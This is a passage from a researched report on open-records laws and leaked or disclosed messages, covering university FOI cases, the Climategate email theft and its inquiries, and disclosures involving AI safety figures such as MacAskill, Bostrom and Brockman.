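Arizona's courts also balance interests, but the researchers lost there. The American Tradition Institute, which had failed to get Mann's emails from UVA, renamed itself the Energy & Environment Legal Institute and sued for the emails of two University of Arizona climate scientists, Jonathan Overpeck and Malcolm Hughes, Mann's co-author on the hockey stick papers. A judge at first accepted the university's decision to withhold most of the emails. An appeals court told him to weigh the interests himself, and in 2016 he ordered the university to release the emails. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and other groups backed the university's appeal in 2017, but the university eventually had to hand them over.

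Hughes's emails to Mann about the same research may have fallen under two different rules, since Virginia kept Mann's copies secret and Arizona released Hughes's. An AI safety researcher with co-authors in several states should probably assume that the least protective state's law will determine what becomes public.

Washington offers researchers even less protection. In 1994 the state's Supreme Court ruled on an animal-welfare group's request for a University of Washington scientist's unfunded grant proposal. The court let the university black out parts that would reveal valuable research ideas, but it recognised no general exemption for academic work. Agencies in the state generally can't ask why someone wants a record. Since a 2015 ruling about a prosecutor's texts, work messages on a private phone have also counted as public records.

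The University of Washington's misinformation researchers, whom Jordan's committee also questioned, therefore had limited grounds for refusing the many records requests they received. In a passage quoted by the Protections for Faculty Working Group, Kate Starbird, who co-founded their centre, said people can abuse such laws by making broad requests that use up employees' time and money, and by misrepresenting whatever they obtain. Politicians and litigants have also used faculty emails obtained through records requests in legislative hearings and lawsuits.

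Britain's open-records law covers nearly all universities, so AI researchers at Oxford and Cambridge are as exposed to records requests as those at Berkeley. The law also covers the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at Oxford but is now an independent nonprofit, so the law doesn't cover its current files.

The UK Parliament added a research exemption to the Freedom of Information Act in 2014. A university can withhold information from a research programme that is still under way and is meant to lead to a published report, if disclosure would be likely to harm the programme, the people taking part or the university. But it must release the information if the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it. The exemption fits an unfinished study of an AI model well, but it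 would do little to protect an email to a minister's adviser, or a programme that had already published everything it planned to.

British universities have two further defences that would be useful to American ones. They can refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of work, or a vexatious one, such as a request that is part of a campaign to wear someone down. They could probably refuse a broad request like Alliance Defending Freedom's under the 18-hour limit alone, although the requester could send a narrower one.

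### What federal grants make reachable

Federal grants also expose some research at private universities to records requests. The National Science Foundation keeps grant applications and progress reports, and anyone can request them under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The agency can black out confidential ideas, and it usually withholds rejected applications. A Stanford team's successful proposal for studying deceptive AI could therefore become public, including its description of the danger.

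The data behind a published study are harder to get. Congress created a narrow exception that allows access to them in 1998, after Harvard researchers declined to release the data behind air-pollution studies that the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on. The exception could cover a team's test questions, the AI model's answers and its scores, but only if the government had based a binding action on the findings. Federal agencies have based few binding rules on AI safety research, so the exception matters little for now. It could matter a lot if Congress ever set safety standards for AI models and an agency cited academic tests to justify them.

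### A Berkeley professor with three email accounts

Suppose a Berkeley professor runs an AI safety lab and serves unpaid on the board of a private nonprofit that is sponsoring an AI bill. She writes about the bill from three email accounts. A group that opposes the bill then asks Berkeley for all her messages about AI legislation.

Suppose a Berkeley AI researcher uses her university account to send a senator's aide a summary of her lab's unpublished test results, and adds that the bill should cover smaller companies. Because Berkeley holds the email and it is about her work, it is almost certainly a public record. The university could argue under *Humane Society* that releasing the results early would harm the research. That argument wouldn't cover the sentence about smaller companies, which a judge would probably order released. The university would most likely release the email with the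 test results blacked out.

From her personal account that evening, she tells the same aide that a company's lobbyist misled the committee. After *San Jose*, Berkeley can't withhold the message merely because it is on Gmail. It would have to say that she was writing as a private citizen. Researchers commonly signal this with a disclaimer. When Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative, endorsed SB 53 in a press release published by the California State Senate, the release described her as speaking "in her personal capacity". A disclaimer helps, but a judge would also look at the message itself. If the professor relied on her lab's results, wrote during a meeting she attended for Berkeley, or later listed her work on the bill as public service in a promotion file, the requester would have a decent argument that this was university business.

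Rothschild's victory would be her best comparison, but it comes from another state and would not be binding. California's act covers writings about "the conduct of the people's business", which is arguably broader than Michigan's "official function".

A Berkeley professor might use her nonprofit account to discuss with the nonprofit's policy director which senators might change their votes. The university did not write, use or keep this message. According to the law firm Kronick Moskovitz Tiedemann & Girard, a California appeals court held in 2013 that the University of California, which includes Berkeley, did not have to obtain information Reuters wanted about the university's private investments. The university had never prepared, owned, used or retained that information. By the same reasoning, a records request probably could not reach the professor's email, provided she was doing the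 nonprofit's work. If she also used that account to organise a Berkeley workshop, those messages could count as university business even though she sent them from a nonprofit address. And if she copied her university account on the email about votes, a group requesting records could ask for that copy. Berkeley might still withhold it as purely personal, but she would depend on the university to make that argument.

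She would probably have to do much of the searching herself. The group can't get the aide's copies, since California lets legislators withhold this kind of correspondence.

### Harassment or accountability

In 2015 the Union of Concerned Scientists published *Freedom to Bully*, in which Michael Halpern argued that companies and activists were using records laws to harass researchers whose findings they disliked. He wanted universities and legislators to protect drafts and private discussions between scientists. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, and Paul Thacker, a journalist who had investigated doctors' industry payments for the US Senate, replied that year in a blog post for the scientific publisher PLOS. They defended the requests as a way to uncover conflicts of interest that scientists don't disclose. PLOS took the post down after scientists complained.

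The people who call the requests harassment can point to the burdens they impose. At Michigan, a targeted professor has to search for every record requested, even those that later turn out to be exempt. The university's lawyers represent the university, not her, it won't pay for her own lawyer, and she may get no relief from her other duties. The working group reported that a university risks fines and the requester's legal fees if it wrongly withholds a document, which encourages it to release too much. Michigan charges requesters a deposit, but the group noted that this deters private individuals more than organisations with money.

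Marchesano (2026), in *CSLDF Answers Call as Predatory Public Records Requests Target the Scientific Community*, sees the recent climate requests as an attempt to "dissuade and overwhelm" researchers because opponents can no longer deny the science. His organisation exists to defend scientists, and he has no special knowledge of the requesters' motives. Neither of the two main groups making the requests answered Harvey and colleagues' questions. But broad requests to dozens of people who study the same legally important subject look more like a campaign than curiosity about any particular professor.

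The best evidence on the other side comes from cases where requesters were right to be suspicious. In early 2015, documents Greenpeace obtained from the Smithsonian Institution showed that Willie Soon, a researcher who blamed the sun for much of global warming, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests. He had not disclosed this funding in at least 11 papers. Soon said money had never influenced his work. Later that year US Right to Know, a group critical of genetically modified food, obtained the emails of Kevin Folta, a University of Florida plant scientist who defended such food. The emails showed that Monsanto, which sells genetically modified seeds, had given $25,000 to his public outreach programme, and that a public relations firm had drafted answers he posted online. Folta said he had done nothing wrong and that the company did not control what he said.

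The Union of Concerned Scientists itself published the Soon documents in a report on fossil fuel companies that July, five months after *Freedom to Bully*. Reporting republished by the National Freedom of Information Coalition described the group as a "fierce advocate for transparency" that was also campaigning to limit records requests aimed at scientists. A group can hold both positions if it wants to expose funding but not drafts. But people might not have looked as hard at Soon's funding if none of them had disliked his conclusions.

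Claudia Polsky, a law professor at Berkeley, defines harassing requests partly by the requester's "subjective ill intent", such as wanting to waste a researcher's time or quote her out of context. Undark's *A Battle Over California's Public Records Law* (2019) notes that this intent is hard to prove. A hostile requester may also find something true. *Open Records, Shuttered Labs* (Polsky 2018) treats the requests as political harassment that obstructs research on subjects including climate change, but its argument for protecting universities' teaching and research does not depend on the requester's motives. This makes Polsky's rule easier to apply, but it would also protect a researcher with something to hide.

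In *Humane Society*, an animal-welfare group suspected that industry had influenced a study of egg farming. The ruling allowed the university to withhold records, including some about the study's funding. Nobody has shown that the study was improper, but the ruling would have made any impropriety harder to discover.

A better rule would make funding agreements, gifts and messages with funders public, and protect drafts, peer reviews and discussions with colleagues. It would have exposed Soon's funding, Monsanto's gift to Folta and probably much of Folta's work with the public relations firm. It would also have protected most of what Cuccinelli wanted from Mann. Some misconduct would stay hidden, such as colleagues agreeing to leave out an awkward result, so Seife and Thacker could still object.

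Open-records laws could both hurt and help AI safety researchers. Critics already accuse them of depending on a few donors linked to effective altruism, and a records request could show what those donors asked for. AI companies also fund university research, sometimes by academics who advise legislators. If a Berkeley professor testified that a safety bill was unnecessary, a records request might be the quickest way for a watchdog like the Midas Project to learn whether OpenAI had funded her research.

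## What did the stolen Climategate emails do, and what answered them?

In November 2009 someone copied emails and files belonging to the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) from a server at the University of East Anglia (UEA) in England and put them online. The unit had been putting off critics' requests for its data for years. Opponents of climate policy called the affair "Climategate" and accused the scientists of faking the evidence for global warming. Several inquiries found that the scientists had faked nothing, but that they and their university had been far too secretive. The first inquiry reported more than four months after the theft, when most people had stopped paying attention.

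### The theft

CRU had only about 16 staff, but it produced one of the main records of land temperatures. Its director, Phil Jones, had worked with Michael Mann, whose emails the University of Virginia later defended.

Whoever got into the back-up server took 160 megabytes of data, including more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010). On 17 November an anonymous message on The Air Vent, a blog sceptical of climate science, offered "a random selection of correspondence, code, and documents".

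The published emails were probably not a random selection. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, counted 1,073 main emails written between March 1996 and 12 November 2009. The published files made up less than 0.3% of those on the server, and the reviewers presumed that someone had picked the emails to support a particular view. Of the 1,073 emails, Jones had written 174, Mann 140 and Jonathan Overpeck 90. Overpeck was one of the two Arizona scientists whose emails a court later ordered released.

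Newspapers around the world reported the story on 20 November, shortly before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty. People at the summit often mentioned the emails. The summit failed to produce a binding treaty, but governments also disagreed about many other things.

The police never found the thief. Norfolk and Suffolk detectives ran the investigation, code-named Operation Cabin, with some help from London's counter-terrorism police, according to Climate Audit's *Norfolk Police Inquiry at East Anglia Ends* (2012). They concluded that outsiders had carried out a "sophisticated and carefully orchestrated attack" over the internet and found no evidence that anyone at the university was involved, Lab Manager reported. Some of CRU's critics had suspected a whistleblower. In late 2011, during the investigation, someone put a second batch of emails online, according to a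 Guardian report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Brit Investigation Concludes 'Sophisticated' Outsiders Hacked E-mails*. The police closed the case in July 2012 because they saw no realistic prospect of identifying anyone within the three-year time limit, according to the BBC's *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry* (2012).

### "Mike's Nature trick" and "hide the decline"

The two best-known phrases in the emails come from one sentence. On 16 November 1999 Jones emailed colleagues about a graph for the front of the World Meteorological Organization's annual statement on the climate. He wrote that he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick" of adding "the real temps" to each line on the graph, from 1981 onwards, and from 1961 for Keith's line, "to hide the decline". Mike was Mann, whose 1998 temperature reconstruction had appeared in the journal *Nature*, and Keith was Keith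 Briffa, who led CRU's work on tree rings.

The graph showed several estimates of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. Scientists make such estimates by comparing tree rings and other natural records with thermometer readings from the period when both exist, then assuming that the same relationship held in earlier centuries. Jones extended the lines to the present with thermometer readings. This was the "trick", a word he later said he had used only to mean a good way of dealing with a problem.

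Briffa's line was a harder case. He had estimated temperatures from the density of tree rings, which followed thermometer readings fairly well until about 1960. After that the density declined, but thermometers showed no matching fall in temperature. Researchers call this mismatch "divergence" and still did not fully understand it in 2010. Jones cut off Briffa's line at 1960 and used thermometer readings from then on. The decline he hid was therefore in the tree-ring estimates.

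Many people wrongly thought Jones had used a trick to hide a fall in the world's temperature. Anyone could have checked this against public thermometer data.

Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic who runs the Climate Audit website, made a better criticism. He told Russell's team that the "trick" was simply deleting inconvenient data from after 1960. Jones answered that leaving out the faulty part was justified if the aim was to show the most likely course of temperatures. He also said he had written the email in haste to people who knew the data.

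Russell and colleagues mostly accepted Jones's account of his intentions, but they found the graph misleading. They did not object in principle to cutting off an unreliable line or joining it to thermometer readings, but they thought Jones should have said he had done both, ideally on the graph itself. The caption mentioned tree rings and "long instrumental records" without explaining where one gave way to the other.

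The omission matters because if trees at some sites failed to record the warmth of recent decades, a reader might reasonably wonder whether they had also missed warm periods in the Middle Ages. Specialists knew about the divergence because CRU's scientists had discussed it openly in their papers, but most people who saw the front of a short annual statement weren't specialists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used a similar graph in its 2001 report, which reached many more people.

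### The requests before the theft

In January 2005, Britain's Freedom of Information Act gave the public a general right to request records. A month later Jones wrote to Mann about McIntyre and another critic, the economist Ross McKitrick, who had both wanted CRU's weather-station data for years. Jones said he thought he would "delete the file rather than send to anyone" if they ever heard about the Act. He reportedly asked another requester why he should share 25 years of work "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it", although scientists are supposed to check each other's data for mistakes.

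In January 2007 UEA logged its first formal request about CRU, for a list of the weather stations behind CRU's temperature record and the raw data from them. The university replied that the raw data were available on other websites. They were, but the requester couldn't tell which stations to look up. After an appeal and several more months, the university released the names of all 4,138 stations.

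UEA logged only seven such requests between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2009, then about 60 in five days starting on 24 July 2009. Most asked about confidentiality agreements covering the station data. They were clearly part of a campaign, since one sender forgot to replace the template's instruction to "insert 5 or so countries that are different from ones already requested".

Sixty requests in a week is a lot for a small unit. The right to refuse vexatious requests may not have helped CRU, because Britain's separate rules on environmental information have no direct equivalent. Even so, Russell and colleagues thought CRU was partly to blame for the campaign, because it had been unhelpful when individuals asked for much the same information.

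Jones's emails about deleting messages were worse. In 2007 and 2008 a critic, David Holland, requested records about how scientists had written the IPCC's 2007 report, known as AR4. On 29 May 2008 Jones wrote to Mann, "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" He added that Keith Briffa would do the same and asked Mann to pass the request on to another scientist. That December, Jones told a colleague that he had deleted "loads of emails" about two months earlier. Within a week, the university's information officer warned him not to delete emails except in the ordinary course of keeping them manageable. Many of the deleted messages probably survived on the back-up server and became public when someone broke into it.

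In January 2010 the deputy information commissioner, Graham Smith, announced that UEA had not dealt with Holland's requests as the law required. In a statement quoted by the Campaign for Freedom of Information (2010), he explained that intentionally preventing the disclosure of requested information is an offence, but that the authorities have to act within six months. That deadline had long passed when the stolen emails revealed what had happened. The campaign had already noticed that the time limit made prosecutions almost impossible, since requesters rarely find out about an offence in time.

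Newspapers reported that UEA had broken the law, as did Corbyn (2010) in *UEA broke FoI law*. According to Silicon UK, the university complained that it had heard about the statement only after the commissioner's office made it. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee pointed out that nobody had investigated, and it thought leaving the matter there was unsatisfactory.

Russell and colleagues then found "clear incitement to delete e-mails" but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information after someone had requested it. This distinction is a little hard to accept, because Jones sent his message to Mann while Holland was making his requests. No court tested the most serious accusation against Jones. The commissioner's office later made UEA sign a formal promise to handle requests properly, the first time it had used this power over freedom of information, according to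 IT Pro's *ICO targets University for FOI procedures*.

### What the inquiries cleared and criticised

Five main inquiries looked into the scientists' conduct. UEA commissioned two, one led by Lord Oxburgh and the other by Sir Muir Russell, a former university head. Pennsylvania State University investigated Mann, who worked there.

| Inquiry | Reported | What it examined | Finding on misconduct |
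|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee | 31 March 2010 | CRU's sharing of data, the emails, and UEA's plans for its own inquiries | The phrases in the emails were not part of "a systematic attempt to mislead" |
| Lord Oxburgh's panel | 14 April 2010 | CRU's scientific work | No scientific misconduct |
| Penn State | July 2010 | Four charges against Mann | Cleared on all four |
| Sir Muir Russell's review | 7 July 2010 | The CRU scientists' honesty, openness, peer reviewing and handling of requests | Rigour and honesty "not in doubt" |
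| Inspector general of the US National Science Foundation | 2011 | Accusations against Mann, whose work the foundation had helped to fund | No misconduct |

The blog Scholars and Rogues (2010) summarised the Oxburgh and Penn State findings. Vergano's *Probe clears scientists in 'Climategate'* reported the Penn State result in USA Today.

Russell's team investigated the most accusations, including one that CRU's scientists had bullied journals into rejecting papers they disliked. In 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas arguing that recent warmth was not unusual. Jones told Mann that he would have nothing more to do with the journal "until they rid themselves of this troublesome editor", which sounds like an attempt to get someone sacked. The journal's publisher admitted that it should have asked for revisions before printing the paper, and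 several of the journal's editors resigned over it. Russell's team decided that the reaction was understandable and did not put undue pressure on the journal, and noted that such rows are common in contested fields.

They also rejected the claim that Jones and Briffa had misused their positions as IPCC authors to keep out opposing research. Each had worked in a large group that shared responsibility for the text, so neither could decide alone what went in.

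The committee and Russell's team still found fault with CRU. The MPs found signs of "a culture of non-disclosure" at CRU and thought UEA had supported it. They accepted that Jones's refusal to publish his raw data and computer code was normal in climate science, but wanted the field to change. Russell's team criticised "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" by the scientists and the university. The team also thought senior managers had left too much to a single information officer, who lacked the standing to challenge professors.

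### Whether the inquiries were independent

Andrew Montford, who had written a book attacking the hockey stick graph, published the fullest case against the three British inquiries. In *Climategate Inquiries*, he argued that all of them were hurried, had unclear terms of reference, and took too little care to choose balanced panels. He also objected that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had let CRU suggest which of its own papers Oxburgh's panel should examine.

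Some of this criticism is fair. Oxburgh's panel reported 23 days after UEA announced the panel. If CRU helped to choose the papers the panel reviewed, a clean result is weaker evidence about CRU's other work. The MPs held only one day of hearings because a general election was coming, and they said they would have preferred a wider inquiry. UEA and Penn State each had an interest in clearing their own scientists.

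Russell's review also had weaknesses that its report acknowledges. The MPs had asked it to interview witnesses in public wherever possible, but it held its interviews in private and produced no transcripts. It interviewed CRU's scientists and other university staff, but accepted only written submissions from the critics. Russell and colleagues reasoned that fairness required them to hear the people they might criticise. They also tried to read more of the emails on the back-up server, but largely failed because there were so many and the police were still investigating. They therefore judged CRU mostly by the emails the thief had chosen to release. This probably made the scientists look worse, but it also means that nobody checked whether the server held anything more damaging.

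UEA, however, maintained that nobody on Russell's team had links to CRU or the IPCC. The review also published most of its evidence and was quite critical of UEA, which had commissioned it. It blamed the university's senior managers, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to please UEA. The House of Commons committee reviewed the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries in a follow-up report, according to UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011), though a parliamentary inquiry had already commented on them. Carbon Brief's *'Time to move on'* (2011) also covered the follow-up report.

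### What the emails did to public opinion

A survey that asked people directly about the emails found that the emails had damaged trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, questioned 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 between late December 2009 and early January 2010. Both samples came from an online panel recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. Between the two surveys, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. The share who trusted scientists on the subject fell by nine points to 74%, but scientists were still trusted by far more people than weather reporters, Barack Obama or the news media were.

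The researchers then tried to work out how much of this was due to the emails. Only 29% of the people they surveyed in 2010 had heard of the story, and about a quarter had followed it at all. Among those who had followed it:

- 53% said it had made them trust climate scientists less, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said it had made them trust scientists more
- 47% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening
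- 69% agreed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse.

About one American in eight said Climategate had made them trust climate scientists less. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals said they had lost trust.

Fewer than 300 respondents had followed the story, so the percentages about them could be off by around six points. The researchers also relied on people's own accounts of why their views had changed. Someone who already distrusted climate scientists might well say that the emails had made him trust them less.

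The emails also can't explain the whole drop in belief, because other polls had recorded it months before the theft. Leiserowitz and colleagues suggest that people had more pressing worries as unemployment rose from 6.6% to 10%. They also point to a large fall in news coverage of global warming since 2007 and an unusually cold December before the second survey. By May 2011, belief that global warming was happening had recovered to 64%, and trust in scientists was at 76%.

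Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who had studied public opinion for 30 years, thought scientists were "overreacting", according to Big Think. He considered it very unlikely that public regard for them had fallen sharply since his 2009 survey, but he based this on how slowly American opinion usually moves, not on a new survey.

The public lost interest quickly. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes how William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google Trends to track how often people searched for "climategate" in November and December 2009. Searches halved every six days, and after 22 days they had fallen to a tenth of their peak. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affairs, which became news at about the same time, faded at the same rate. People also searched for "global warming hoax" and similar phrases less often in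 the year after the emails came out than in the year before.

Anderegg concluded that the belief that these events had permanently damaged public trust was "just not true". That goes further than search data can support. As Carbon Brief pointed out, people who look up an alleged hoax may want evidence of wrongdoing or an explanation, and the study did not claim to measure changes in opinion. Searches could also have dropped off because people had already made up their minds.

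The two studies are compatible. Most people never heard about the emails or soon forgot them, while a minority who already doubted global warming became more distrustful. That minority kept discussing the emails. A later study, described in DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), found that sceptical blogs grew more interested in Climategate as the public lost interest.

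The emails also influenced some people who had more sway than their numbers suggest. Maibach (2011) reported that the affair had undermined belief in global warming among American television weather forecasters, whom many viewers trust on the subject. Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists, and Ken Cuccinelli cited the emails when he demanded Mann's files from the University of Virginia. The scientists suffered most. Jones and his staff received death threats, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Police Close Climategate Inquiry*, and Jones said in an interview that he had considered suicide.

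### Which answers worked, and how fast

UEA replied to the accusations within a week. On 24 November 2009 its head of research, Trevor Davies, said that more than 95% of the raw station data had been public for years and that nothing in the emails undermined CRU's published papers. He turned out to be right about the science, but he worked for the accused institution, so he was unlikely to persuade anyone who suspected a cover-up. A week later Jones stepped aside as director, and on 3 December the university announced Russell's review.

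Redoing the calculation was the best answer to the charge of fabrication. Russell's team downloaded thermometer records from two public archives in the United States. In less than two days, and without help from CRU, they wrote a program to calculate average global land temperatures since the nineteenth century. They ran it on two sets of unadjusted data and one set that other scientists had adjusted for things like relocated weather stations. All three results agreed very well with CRU's.

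This refuted the accusation that CRU had withheld the raw data, since anyone could download them. It also showed that CRU's adjustments, which affected about a tenth of its stations, had not created the warming, because the warming appeared without them. A sceptic could repeat the test without trusting Russell, UEA or anyone else involved.

The test showed that CRU had processed the records honestly, but not that the records were free of problems, such as cities growing up around weather stations. Russell and colleagues left such questions to scientists. The test also could not show whether the tree-ring graph was fair or whether Jones had deleted emails, because those questions were about what people had done.

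The re-run was also late. Russell's team published the results almost eight months after the theft, although the program took less than two days to write. Statisticians with no connection to CRU could probably have produced something similar before the Copenhagen summit ended, if someone had asked them.

The inquiries persuaded people more slowly, and mostly those who were still willing to change their minds. The environmental columnist George Monbiot had called for Jones to resign soon after the emails came out. Monbiot (2010), in *Filth and Fury*, published the day after Russell's report, decided on balance that this had been wrong and that Jones "should hang on – but only just". He still thought Jones had said some very stupid things and might have broken the law. A report that found nothing to criticise would probably have been less persuasive to someone like him. Montford and other committed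 critics were not persuaded.

By the usual measure of public attention, though, every inquiry reported too late. The MPs' report came out 134 days after the emails, when searches had been negligible for months. The findings were still useful to journalists, universities and politicians, who keep asking about accusations long after most people have forgotten them.

Opening the data took longest. The MPs had urged climate scientists to publish their raw data and full methods, including their computer code, and Russell's team told CRU to release enough information with each paper for others to repeat the work. By January 2011 UEA was hiring staff to put more than 20 years of CRU's data in one place, but this was far too late to help with the scandal. Russell's team thought early release would probably have prevented "much subsequent grief". They were probably right about the 2009 campaign, since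 its organisers would have had less to ask for.

It would not have helped with Holland's requests, which were for scientists' correspondence about the IPCC's report. Russell and colleagues noted that British academics were unsure whether the law protected drafts and letters to colleagues. They recommended that the information commissioner consider protecting such documents, as American rules on federally funded research already did. Parliament added its exemption for unfinished research four years later.

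## What has happened when private messages about AI safety became public?

Since 2022, lawsuits and an old mailing list have made public private messages by several people connected with AI safety. The proven damage to institutions has been fairly small, much smaller than the amount of commentary suggests. The messages that hurt people most concerned their dealings with rich donors, showed them privately doubting what they were telling others, or contained offensive remarks from long ago. Emails about campaign strategy might do as much harm, but none from an AI safety group seem to have become public.

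### MacAskill's texts to Elon Musk

In 2022, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, advised the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave money to AI safety work. That March, MacAskill texted Musk to encourage him to meet Bankman-Fried, who he said had "for a while been potentially interested in purchasing" Twitter to improve it. He relayed Bankman-Fried's estimate that he could easily invest $1 billion to $3 billion, and could manage up to $8 billion without outside financing.

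Twitter sued Musk in Delaware after he tried to back out of his agreement to buy the company. His texts became public through pretrial discovery at the end of September, Fortune (2022) reported. MacAskill had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody needed to ask him for his messages with Musk because Musk had copies.

The texts also gave the misleading impression that Musk had brushed Bankman-Fried off. In one, Musk asked him, "Sorry, who is sending this message?" According to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022), the two men later spoke by phone, and it was Bankman-Fried who decided not to invest.

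At first, the texts were a story about who might pay for Twitter, with MacAskill as the go-between. FTX collapsed six weeks later, and the same texts then showed a leading effective altruist recommending Bankman-Fried, whom a jury would later convict of fraud. It is hard to say how much they hurt MacAskill, since his work for Bankman-Fried's fund was already public and would have embarrassed him anyway. Groups that had taken FTX's money, such as the Center for AI Safety, would have had to answer the bankruptcy estate's questions even if MacAskill had never texted Musk.

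### Nick Bostrom's old email

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, an academic subject. He directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also worked on AI safety. As a student in London in the 1990s, he posted to the Extropians mailing list, an unmoderated forum about science fiction and future technologies. In a thread about offensive ways of communicating, he used a racial slur and wrote that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people. He says he apologised within 24 hours. The email stayed in the list's archive for 26 years.

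Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023; nobody had hacked or subpoenaed it. He explains in *Apology for an Old Email* that he had heard someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and feared they would extract the most offensive parts for a smear campaign. Publishing first let him put his apology next to the email, but journalists still led with the worst of it, as in The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email*.

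People then argued about the apology itself. Bostrom called the email disgusting and said it had never represented his views. But he did not answer whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability, saying only that it was not his field and that he would leave the debate to others. Many readers had wanted a plain no. One commenter on *I support Bostrom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending him, thought less of him as a "grand strategist for humanity" if this was the best apology he could honestly write.

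An Oxford spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that the university condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and was investigating. One student said the email had "tainted" her experience of Oxford. Bostrom kept his post, and in August the university told him in a letter that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He chose which part of the letter to publish, so he may have left out some criticism.

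Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Bostrom left the university. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the email resurfaced. The email probably did not help the institute in that dispute, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

Critics of AI safety groups still look for personal opinions to use against them. In an article about METR, the Foundation for Freedom Online complained that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders. That is an ordinary political opinion, much milder than anything in Bostrom's email, but it has just as little to do with whether METR tests AI models well.

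### Greg Brockman's journal

The most quoted evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came from the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. He wrote the main entries in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit and Musk was its biggest donor. The founders wanted to create a for-profit company to raise more money, but Musk wanted control of it, and negotiations broke down that September.

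OpenAI had to give Musk's lawyers the journal in discovery, though the court at first kept it under seal. In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted parts of it when she refused to end the case before trial. She ruled that Brockman's entries could be read in several ways, one of which would support Musk's fraud claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk’s best evidence* (2026). The court unsealed more extracts that month.

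On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". In another entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had deceived him.

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of quoting selectively and printed longer extracts beside the lines his lawyers had used. In its best example, the lawyers had written that Musk insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". But in the notes of the call they were quoting, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". Leaving out that he was talking about a for-profit company changed his meaning at least as much as critics changed Phil Jones's when they quoted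 "hide the decline".

The longer extracts helped Brockman less. OpenAI explained that Musk had demanded that Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever commit to the nonprofit, and that they never agreed because they thought it would be dishonest to do so and then create a for-profit company without him. This is plausible, since someone who writes that a promise would be a lie may be deciding not to make it. But the same entry continued "the true answer is that we want him out", which Musk's lawyers had not quoted in the passage OpenAI was answering.

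In releasing the longer extract, OpenAI also exposed someone who had no part in the dispute. The extract included Brockman's notes of Musk grumbling about other donors, including "dustin", who had given money but "doesn't even show up personally". This was presumably Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy has funded a lot of AI safety work.

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him why he had not given most of his earnings to the company's nonprofit foundation (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman had written the note about $1 billion only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. That timing was much more damaging than the ambition alone, which is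 common among founders.

In January, Swift (2026) wrote in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* that the journal would probably be a major problem for OpenAI. It led to an uncomfortable day in court, but the jury took less than two hours to decide the case on Musk's delay in suing, according to Michigan Public (2026), so nobody knows what the jurors thought of the journal.

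Texts between Altman and a former OpenAI executive also became public and inspired memes and parody songs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

One of these colleagues was Sutskever, whom lawyers questioned under oath in October 2025 about the board's attempt to remove Altman two years earlier. Describing private conversations from memory, he testified that the board had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and that Helen Toner, then a board member, had suggested it. Toner could correct him only after the transcript was public and people had begun dissecting it. "This part is false," she wrote on social media. She said that she had not arranged the board's call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was also wrong about how much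 the other board members had supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

### How the journal reached a second lawsuit

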